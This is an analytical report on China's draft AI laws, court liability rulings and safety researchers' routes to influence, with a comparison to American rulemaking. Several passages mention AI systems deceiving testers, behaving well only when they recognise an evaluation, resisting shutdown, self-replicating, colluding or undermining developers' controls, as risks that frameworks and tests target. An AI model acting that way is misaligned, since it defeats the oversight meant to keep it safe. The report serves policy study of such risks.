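The courts have meanwhile settled some of these questions without a new law. Under the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion, a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, told China Central Television (*人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！*, 2026) that the main dispute during drafting was whether rules would hold back the industry. He also said that open-source developers could escape liability because they share their work for free and can't control what others later do with it.

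Safety researchers worry about open models because of that same lack of control. The court's official commentary does raise the duty of care for developers and providers as their systems become more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

### Extreme risks

The first CASS draft went further on advanced AI than any binding Chinese rule of the time. Article 43 would have required developers of foundation models (large models with many possible uses) to commission a yearly "social responsibility report" from an independent body with mostly external members. Articles 25 and 50 called for human control of AI, even when it operates autonomously. Jason Zhou saw these provisions as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were beginning to agree about the risks. But the draft did not define a foundation model,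 and a social responsibility report is a weak safeguard against a model that resists shutdown.

Article 9 of the 2024 draft, in CSET's translation, requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. The draft also calls for value alignment in artificial general intelligence, meaning that such a system should pursue aims people accept.

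Zhou Hui made the strongest proposal in a 2025 essay separate from his team's draft law. Citing leading AI scientists, he wrote that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. According to Concordia AI, he wanted the State Council to have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. The power would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the 2023 generative AI rule exempts. Zhou presented it as a further step to take after a comprehensive law passes, which hasn't happened yet.

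The theory behind the Zhejiang draft is less favourable to this kind of intervention. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* that sets out the same theory, warns that "risk anxiety" can come to dominate regulation. It lists the fear that AI will eventually dominate humans as one source of that anxiety, and criticises laws built around lists of risks.

A safety researcher would still approve of some of the Zhejiang draft's measures, particularly those for autonomy and access to tools. The draft covers research and testing as well as public use. It would have more difficulty with a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being assessed, since such a model could earn a high grade for maturity and then receive more important tasks.

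### How the law slipped down the agenda

The law never had a fixed date, and official plans became vaguer about it after 2024.

| Date | Source | Position on an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | Draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the legislature |
| 2025 | State Council plan | Draft AI law no longer listed |
| March 2026 | NPC Standing Committee's work report | More research on AI legislation |
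| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee plan | Research and draft; debate if circumstances allow |
| 31 July 2026 | Planning commission | Speed up the AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | Planning commission | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

Zhang Linghan herself pointed out the omission in 2025, in a newspaper commentary that Geopolitechs quoted. But the Standing Committee's own 2025 plan kept the law as a preliminary item, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.

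The legislature then took a smaller step, revising the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 to add Article 20, on AI. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported that Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature's legal staff, presented the bill as a response to new developments and challenges. Under Article 20 the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improves ethics guidelines, strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight, and promotes the use of AI in cybersecurity.

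Concordia AI noted that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support, and read it as a sign that China preferred to add AI to existing laws. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, sees it more favorably, telling Legal Daily (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*, 2026) that the AI provisions give a solid legal basis for making the technology reliable and controllable. Both views can be right, because CAC can cite a general clause in a future rule even if the clause requires nothing of companies today.

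Lawmakers are also addressing AI in industry-specific laws. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that they reviewed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

### The argument over whether to have a law

Legal scholars disagree among themselves, so the setback cannot be blamed only on officials ignoring the experts. In 2024 the editors of a university journal called support for faster AI legislation the mainstream academic view, but noted disputes about what the law should aim to do and contain. In late 2025 Zhou Hui acknowledged that China's legal community had not reached a consensus on whether the country needed a comprehensive law.

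Zhou argues that China needs a national AI law because it now relies on broad principles, rules for particular sectors and low-ranking regulations, which leaves authority unclear and enforcement weak. He rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later. Zhi would wait until officials understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules work. He argues that AI has so many uses that a single law could end up as a set of empty principles, while specific rules, court cases and local experiments provide experience for a better law later.

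Zhi's conditions are sensible for ordinary products but work badly for a technology that keeps changing, since officials may never feel they understand it well enough. Waiting also leaves existing safeguards, such as algorithm filing and safety assessments, in departmental rules, which have less authority than higher-ranking law. Zhi himself wants to move these two safeguards into higher-ranking law within three to five years.

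Members of the legislature's staff have also taken part in the debate. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of its Legislative Affairs Commission, wrote an article setting out what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls a tailored approach to AI law. MLex found some new priorities in the article but also continuity with earlier policy.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

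The government's interest in an AI law has grown again. At a press conference in July 2026, the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up "the AI law", according to TMTPost. In November, Wang Ruomeng of the same commission spoke of building the main parts of a system of AI laws and regulations, alongside separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. That could mean one basic law and several narrower ones.

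But the planning commission does not schedule bills in the legislature, and the Standing Committee has been more cautious. In its 2026 plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the committee asks "the relevant parties" to proceed with research and drafting, and leaves debate until circumstances permit. The plan doesn't name those parties or set a date for a first reading.

In March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, made a firm commitment to laws on cross-border corruption and on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, but promised only more research on AI, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the committee adopted both laws on 6 November. The AI item it approved that day was an agreement to establish an international organisation for AI cooperation.

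None of the official plans supports the 2027 date that some people expect for a national AI law. Cowhig put that year in his headline, but it was already in the question he asked ChatGPT. The legislature has not opened a public consultation on an AI bill. Until it publishes a bill, scholars who want to change the text have to reach the people drafting it.

### What the drafts have achieved

The drafts' most distinctive ideas have had little success. A permit system based on a negative list and a category of critical AI would both be easy to recognise in a later rule, but there is no sign of either in CAC's main AI rules. The Cybersecurity Law's new clause shares some themes with the drafts, such as ethics and risk monitoring, but those themes were common in Chinese policy long before, so the overlap does not show where the clause came from.

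The 2026 court opinion is a closer match because, like version 2.0 of the CASS draft, it protects open-source developers. But nobody has shown that the judges took the idea from a scholars' draft. China's Civil Code already makes fault the normal basis of liability, and the government had its own reasons to favour open models.

In some cases the scholars seem to have followed the regulators. Sun's list of features for classifying AI starts with where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. TC260 had graded risks by the same three features a year earlier. The Zhejiang drafters published their rules on agents six months after CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on the subject. Building on official categories makes a draft easier for officials to use, but makes it harder to tell later who influenced whom.

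Scholars' proposals may become binding sooner through local law. While working on its national draft, the Zhejiang team also studied two draft regulations for the city of Hangzhou, one of them on the AI industry. *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* (2026), a report in the local business newspaper 每日商报, describes the AI industry draft as the first in China with a separate chapter on open source. The draft would shield providers of open-source data from some liability and introduce graded safety assessments for open-source technology. The city's planning agency wrote it, and it is not public which parts, if any, came from the university. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine Outlook, describes such local laws as exploratory steps toward later national safety rules.

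The drafts also brought rival experts and companies together. Zhou and Zhang, who led competing drafts, later wrote the *Science* article with staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simplifying China's existing rules, possibly through a single AI law, and asked developers for better evidence that their safety measures work. If a ministry starts serious work on a draft, this group will already have agreed on some of the basics.

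### Lawyers and engineers

Lawyers have dominated this work. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024) is a symposium on the AI law, published in the journal that carried the 2024 account of the academic mainstream. Most of the eight contributors came from law schools, and one worked at CAICT. According to Red Star News, a law school, an institute for digital law and two institutes for legislation launched the first Zhejiang draft on 24 September 2026.

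Engineers had some influence through the companies. The Zhejiang team visited more than 20 AI firms in Hangzhou and some large internet companies, and talked to ministries. Over nearly half a year and five rounds of revision, it cut its draft from 174 articles to 99. The firms presumably explained which duties would be expensive or impractical, but a researcher studying deception or loss of control would give a different kind of advice.

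Safety researchers have mostly influenced these drafts indirectly. Zhou Hui cited scientists' warnings when he proposed the power to suspend AI, and Concordia AI organised the translation of the first CASS draft, which helped foreigners read it. Neither is evidence that safety researchers helped write a draft.

The Zhejiang draft needs technical help. Sun told Red Star News that his team still had to work out how to test a system's cognitive maturity and how large a gap between ability, maturity and task should count as a mismatch.

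## How safety researchers seek influence, and what limits them

Sun's team needs people who can measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves without supervision. Chinese researchers who study extreme risks do this kind of work, but they have had little involvement in the draft laws. They brief senior officials, set up institutions, publish tests that a regulator could adopt, and use their standing abroad to gain attention in China. Officials now share much of the researchers' vocabulary, but it is much harder to find a duty on companies that resulted from the researchers' efforts.

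### A lecture to the Politburo

In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, held only its second study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

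Zheng's briefing to the Politburo in April gave him the best access an expert in China could hope for, but it is hard to tell what he achieved with it, because his lecture is not public. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he spoke publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI for the first time, according to Concordia AI's newsletter issue *Special Edition* (2025). He warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also argued that rushing to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight, even if it gave a company or country a temporary advantage. He may have given the Politburo the same warnings, or he may have kept to less sensitive subjects.

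The Politburo's wording has lasted. Xi Jinping asked for much the same systems in July 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, and the Party's Central Committee and the State Council did so again that October. But the leadership had committed to overseeing AI safety before Zheng's lecture. In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Central Committee set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out in a 2024 talk that the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, put AI safety alongside biological security and natural disasters and stressed prevention (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). So Zheng may have helped make an existing plan more specific.

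Foreign scientists sometimes gain access to senior officials too. Around the 2025 conference, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, and later met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he discussed it at length in public that week, but the official accounts don't specify which risks the meetings covered.

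In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that *Qiushi* did not call for slowing AI down.

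The computer scientist Andrew Yao had been giving similar warnings for years. In 2024 he told the Shanghai conference, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Nobody has shown that *Qiushi*'s editors got the idea from him or his colleagues, and by late 2026 they could have found it in many places. Still, Yao and others had made it respectable for a senior Chinese scientist to give such warnings.

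Company founders also have access to China's leaders. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Officials who hear about catastrophic risk may also hear from founders about China's chance to catch up with America.

### A safety institute without staff

Researchers had more control over the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study the safety of advanced AI. Some well-connected Chinese experts wanted China to have a counterpart that could talk to those institutes.

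Safety researchers argued publicly for a Chinese AI safety institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an American AI researcher, raised the idea. The following month Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, called for such an institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared, purportedly representing a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

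The experts finally launched CnAISDA in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Another member, CCID, is an industrial development centre under MIIT that had little previous involvement in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or may represent development interests.

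Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng are the best-known scientists and scholars involved in the association. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads Tsinghua CISS, became its public champion, although its website does not mention her. The association lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua.

CnAISDA lacks most of what makes the British institute useful. As of mid-2025, it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Some members test models, but the association doesn't, and nothing suggests that it can require a company to hand over a model before release.

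The government's reasons for supporting CnAISDA help explain this. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. The association's website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. An official of the NDRC, China's planning commission, confirmed in July 2025 that several institutions had set up the association with government support.

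The association's first big event in China was a session on development and safety at the 2025 World AI Conference, the first main session of the conference to focus on AI safety. There, CAICT and the industry alliance released a revised version of the companies' 2024 safety commitments, with five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. Companies now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to pay more attention to misuse in high-risk settings. But the text did not define those risks, and it no longer mentioned agents or robots. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was not among the signatories of the revised version.

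Before the conference, Singer and colleagues proposed it as an early test of the association's domestic influence, based on how seriously leaders engaged and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were modest. Premier Li said that humans should always control AI, and the conference published an action plan that included shared safety testing and exchanging information about threats, but the plan named no government body to carry it out.

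### Red lines and risk indices

Officials who worry about loss of control still need specific measures to require of companies. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI proposed such measures in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the model, reducing the risks, and deciding who in the company is responsible.

The thresholds come in two kinds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that developers should not accept. The framework covers seven areas:

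- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI that does AI research without adequate control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

The lab published a technical report alongside it, in which researchers tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed these lines.

The red lines set the thresholds that the companies' 2024 commitments lacked. They also treat each danger separately instead of averaging results across risks, as the 2025 standard for generative AI does, so a model's good answers about copyright can't offset its helping someone make a nerve agent.

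The framework builds on what the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion to ability. At the 2025 conference, the NDRC official who spoke about CnAISDA praised the idea as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The idea had therefore reached the planning commission, but the praise is not evidence that the commission acted on it.

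Zhou also has a more practical way to seek influence, as chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. His vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. TC260's priorities, published four days later, included agent safety and guardrails, along with AI companions and data protection. Zhou can propose the lab's red lines in the group, but he has to persuade colleagues whose institutions mostly deal with cyberattacks, crime and products already on the market.

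CAC could use such tests without a new law. In her 2024 talk, Ng argued that regulators could use the algorithm registry and its safety self-assessments to address extreme risks. If they became worried about biological weapons, for example, they could ask developers to assess that risk in their filings. This is probably the easiest way for a safety test to become binding in China, though CAC has not yet tried it.

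Concordia AI also tries to influence policy by measuring risk over time. It runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, where it evaluates leading models independently of their developers. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

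Results like these could give CAICT a reason to raise loss of control above the medium-low priority it assigned in 2025. However, the index does not measure the probability of a disaster, so a severalfold rise does not mean a disaster is several times as likely. There is no public sign that an agency has used the platform to make a decision, but Concordia AI belongs to Zhou's working group and can present its findings to people who write standards.

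Shanghai AI Lab has much greater resources, but it competes with the companies it might evaluate. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reports from that year's conference, describes the lab as perhaps China's most capable tester of advanced models. Paul Triolo, who wrote that part, points out that the lab learned to test models by building its own. He found little public evidence that it could legally demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected whether regulators approved a model.

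### Authority from abroad

Chinese safety researchers have often gained standing at home by working with prominent foreigners. In May 2023 several Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others signed an open letter from Oxford with Western scientists that October. Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Ng later worked on the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio led after the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues argue that this work helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth.

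Yao is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have produced several joint statements. The "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025 called for red lines that other countries could verify, safety assurances from developers, and research into systems that are safe by design. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying signed it, as did researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. The main dangers described in earlier statements were future ones, but the "Shanghai Consensus" warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls. The signatories may have prepared officials to take such behaviour seriously by the time TC260 described it in its framework 14 months later.

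CnAISDA is the clearest case of researchers adapting a foreign idea for use in China. The companies' safety commitments are another, since they followed those from the Seoul summit, but such imported promises may have little effect. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

The World AI Conference lets researchers bring foreign guests, officials and companies together in China. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among the more than 100 held there in 2025, up from 15 the year before. In 2026 Xi attended for the first time and devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo's circle at the conference that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". The joke suggests how closely Xi's language had come to resemble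 that of safety researchers, but he used the same speech to promote the spread of AI around the world.

Foreign connections can also make safety researchers' cause look foreign. Warnings of an AI doomsday seem remote and distinctly Western to many people in China, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A Chinese researcher who repeated the call that month would have been siding with American companies against the ministry.

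Concordia AI faced this problem soon afterwards. That autumn its staff briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and met technology companies in New York and Washington. They discussed Chinese safety research and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced* (Maxwell, 2026). The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia AI can explain Chinese views, but it can't answer that question on the government's behalf.

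Being well known abroad doesn't guarantee researchers a role in official diplomacy. Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation to the 2024 AI talks with the United States in Geneva, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*.

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. It compares AI safety with climate change, which it says they came to take seriously in its own right after a turning point in the late 2000s. The comparison is encouraging, but clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and gave the country products to sell, while a test that delays a model's release offers no similar benefit.

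### More papers, little independent money

Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half year, and 11 key research groups. The monthly count reached about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). By then Concordia AI had identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

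Paper counts are a weak measure of influence. Researchers everywhere were publishing more about AI in these years, and a paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests counts the same as one on detecting deception. But more research groups mean more people who could sit on a standards committee or check a company's claims.

There is no good figure for how much money China's safety researchers have. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs. Nobody can confirm this from national statistics. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, including 14.6 billion (about 2 billion dollars) for scientific research, but the amount that went to AI safety is unknown.

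More than three-quarters of those donations came from companies. A safety group that wanted to criticise AI developers would have trouble raising money from them. It could sell its services instead, but its customers would often be the same developers.

Foreign foundations can't easily fund AI safety research in China. Under the country's law on overseas NGOs, a foreign nonprofit may carry out or finance activities there only if it registers an office or files each temporary activity through a Chinese partner and sends the money through the partner's bank account. Researchers therefore have good reason to work at a university or a state laboratory, where salaries and computing power are already available.

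### Growth and political content come first

Safety researchers' concerns compete with goals that officials can measure. The State Council's "AI+" plan aims to raise adoption of AI agents and the newest smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local leaders are judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues. A mayor can report the jobs and taxes gained by attracting an AI company, but gets no credit for preventing an accident.

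Security officials usually focus first on AI's political risks. In a September 2026 essay on six kinds of AI risk, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, began with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to turn the public against the Party. He called for stronger Party leadership, closer control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not for slower development. Lee concludes that the researchers and officials concerned with frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial agencies.

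Companies respond to the same incentives. A developer can quickly lose its business if its chatbot insults a leader, but may face no penalty if its model has learned to deceive testers. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to people at the 2026 conference, found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Some of the people he spoke to said that American limits on chip sales made safety worse by leaving less computing power for tests. That may be partly true, but companies that want more chips also benefit from making this argument.

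Graylin thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support from Chinese regulators, and that researchers would do better to propose shared measures against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical harm. Six weeks later a CAC official publicly named "extreme loss of control" as a risk, and TC260 and *Qiushi* followed that autumn. Graylin was therefore probably too pessimistic about what regulators would discuss, though he may still be right about what they will require of companies. In the same collection, Triolo was more hopeful, describing a maturing network in which Shanghai builds the tests and Beijing's institutes work out which risks matter.

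Officials' confidence in state power may be another obstacle. In the Straits Times report, Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to an out-of-control AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who believe this would work even after a model has spread have less reason to pay for prevention.

### What researchers can say in public

Chinese experts can talk openly about AI destroying humanity, as Yao did. Foreign warnings circulate too. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. An influential WeChat account posted an earnest summary the next day, according to *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026).

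Blaming the Party or campaigning against its plans is riskier. Most of the leading researchers work for universities and state-backed laboratories, and university presidents are generally Party officials. The China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. Nobody can measure how much this affects safety research, because nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to make. A researcher might well publish a worrying test result and still avoid asking why CAC had approved the model.

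Insiders also sometimes defend national policy against other safety researchers. In the article that announced CnAISDA, Fu Ying disputed Bengio's warnings about open models, arguing that their transparency makes faults easier to find even if it also makes misuse easier. Her view is defensible, but it also suited Chinese developers and the government.

Scientists who want to help write Chinese AI standards generally have to work on documents that contain political censorship, because very few of the standards have none. According to the China Media Project, two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the 2025 standards, which include tests for political content. The two may have had nothing to do with those tests.

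If officials ignore a researcher's advice, the researcher has nowhere else to take it. Chinese courts offer no practical way to make CAC change a rule or deal with a new danger, and there are no independent campaign groups that could publicize a failed safety test and keep up the pressure. Since 2023 the Charity Law has included a clause that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership, which is likely to discourage people from founding such groups.

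### Whether insiders move faster

The main argument for working from the inside is that trusted experts can speak directly to the people who decide, without first winning over the public, and that the state can act quickly once its leaders agree. CnAISDA's history offers some support for this. Its founders went from a panel discussion to a government-backed launch in about eight months, without a court case or a campaign. Singer and colleagues see it as a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years.

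So far, though, insiders have been quick mainly at setting up organizations and spreading ideas. Xue's committee called for human control of AI in 2021. Five years later, the CAC still didn't require companies to test whether a model would resist that control. The delivery riders' clause, which had public anger behind it, took less than a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because riders were already dying on the roads, while loss of control was mostly hypothetical until recently. But it suggests that outside pressure can work faster than private advice when the state allows it.

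Advisers also have to keep officials' trust. One who publicly attacked a regulator for ignoring a risk might not be invited back, and the adviser's colleagues would notice. This gives advisers a reason to ask for what officials are nearly ready to do anyway, which makes the advisers' influence look greater than it is. They may press much harder in private, but outsiders can't check.

Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI incident could quickly turn Beijing's attention from innovation to risk. Insiders would be most useful then, if they had proposals ready. If regulators responded to an AI accident as fast as CAC responded to the Zao app in 2019, they would have to use whatever tests already existed. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have written some tests for deception and self-replication.

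## Comparison with American and European consultation

A researcher who sends CAC a test for deception has no right to an answer. An American agency writing a binding rule must usually respond publicly to serious technical comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. But the United States makes much of its AI policy outside this procedure, so the contrast with China is smaller for AI than for, say, air pollution. The European Union let outside experts lead the drafting of its code for developers of advanced AI, and it published each draft.

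### How an American agency makes a rule

Congress set the basic procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules under section 553 of the act, through what lawyers call informal or notice-and-comment rulemaking, according to Garvey (2017), in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*. It usually works like this:

1. The agency gathers information and drafts a proposal, using a power that Congress has given it.
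2. If the rule is significant, for example because it would affect the economy by $100 million a year, a White House office reviews the draft. This is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA).
3. The agency publishes the proposal with its legal authority, reasoning and evidence.
4. Anyone may send written comments. Most agencies post them in a public online file, called a docket.
5. The agency considers the comments and decides what to change. OIRA may then review the text again.
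6. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation that responds to the significant comments.
7. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to overturn it.

*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) points out that the public has a right to participate in rulemaking but not to influence the outcome. An agency can read many objections and still issue its proposal unchanged.

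The courts gave the comment stage much of its force. From the 1970s, judges made agencies explain their decisions more fully and became more likely to overturn a rule if the agency hadn't responded meaningfully to comments. In 2015 the Supreme Court described answering significant comments as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself. A comment is generally significant if it raises a relevant point that would require changing the rule if the agency accepted it.

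Judges ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", given the information it had at the time, and they usually defer to the agency on scientific questions. Suppose an agency proposed to test AI models with a bank of questions, and a researcher showed that the models could recognise the test. If the agency kept the test, it would have to explain why, but it wouldn't have to adopt an alternative the researcher proposed.

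OIRA, like the Chinese ministries, sees the text again after the public has commented. Research on 2005 to 2011, summarised by Yackee, found that the text of contentious rules changed by 18 percent on average during this last review when interest groups had lobbied OIRA about them. If a clause is softer in the final American rule than in the draft, the change may therefore have come from the White House rather than a commenter. Researchers could measure the changes during OIRA's review because they had the version that the agency sent to OIRA. CAC hasn't published the equivalent Chinese text, which is the version of the generative AI rule that it approved in May 2023.

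### Who changes the final rule

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether American agencies listen mainly to business. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, companies and their associations sent over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent.

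Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias. Yackee and Yackee's result also does not show how much the comments themselves influenced the rules, since a company that comments on a rule has often already talked to the agency.

Newer studies use language models to read far more comments than human coders could. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and matches the points in comments to particular provisions. Where a comment matched a provision the agency had modified, the agency had adopted the commenter's wording in about 11 percent of cases and taken up the substance in its own words in a further 12 percent. For provisions the agency had added, the figures were 26 and 32 percent.

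These percentages cover only comments on provisions that changed, and the agencies kept about half of the proposed provisions as they were, so the percentages do not measure a commenter's chances of success. Human reviewers also confirmed only 80 percent of the cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing. Still, the study is good evidence that American officials sometimes copy from public comments.

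The results look different when researchers start from the rule instead of the comment. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and extracted 12,243 proposed obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from 29 of them. They found relevant comments on only 684. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. But among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference could have been due to chance.

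Most of the EPA's revisions affected obligations that nobody had commented on. Fan and Yao's software may have missed some relevant comments, but it would have had to miss a great many to reverse that finding. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised it. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, legal deadlines, the threat of lawsuits and the agency's own second thoughts explain most changes.

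The duty to respond also leads American agencies to write many replies that change nothing. Love's study of 854 federal rules found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court, and that they often cite comments they reject, especially from well-resourced groups.

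Commenters are more likely to win modest changes than major ones. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with a large economic impact, U.S. agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied in detail to objections to a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. In 2023, CAC was similarly more willing to fix unworkable duties than to give up its aims.

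*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the only one of these studies to focus on AI, examined 2,664 substantial comments in 40 federal dockets on AI. It covers the evidence that commenters offered but not what agencies did with it. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses and about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. About 42 percent of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

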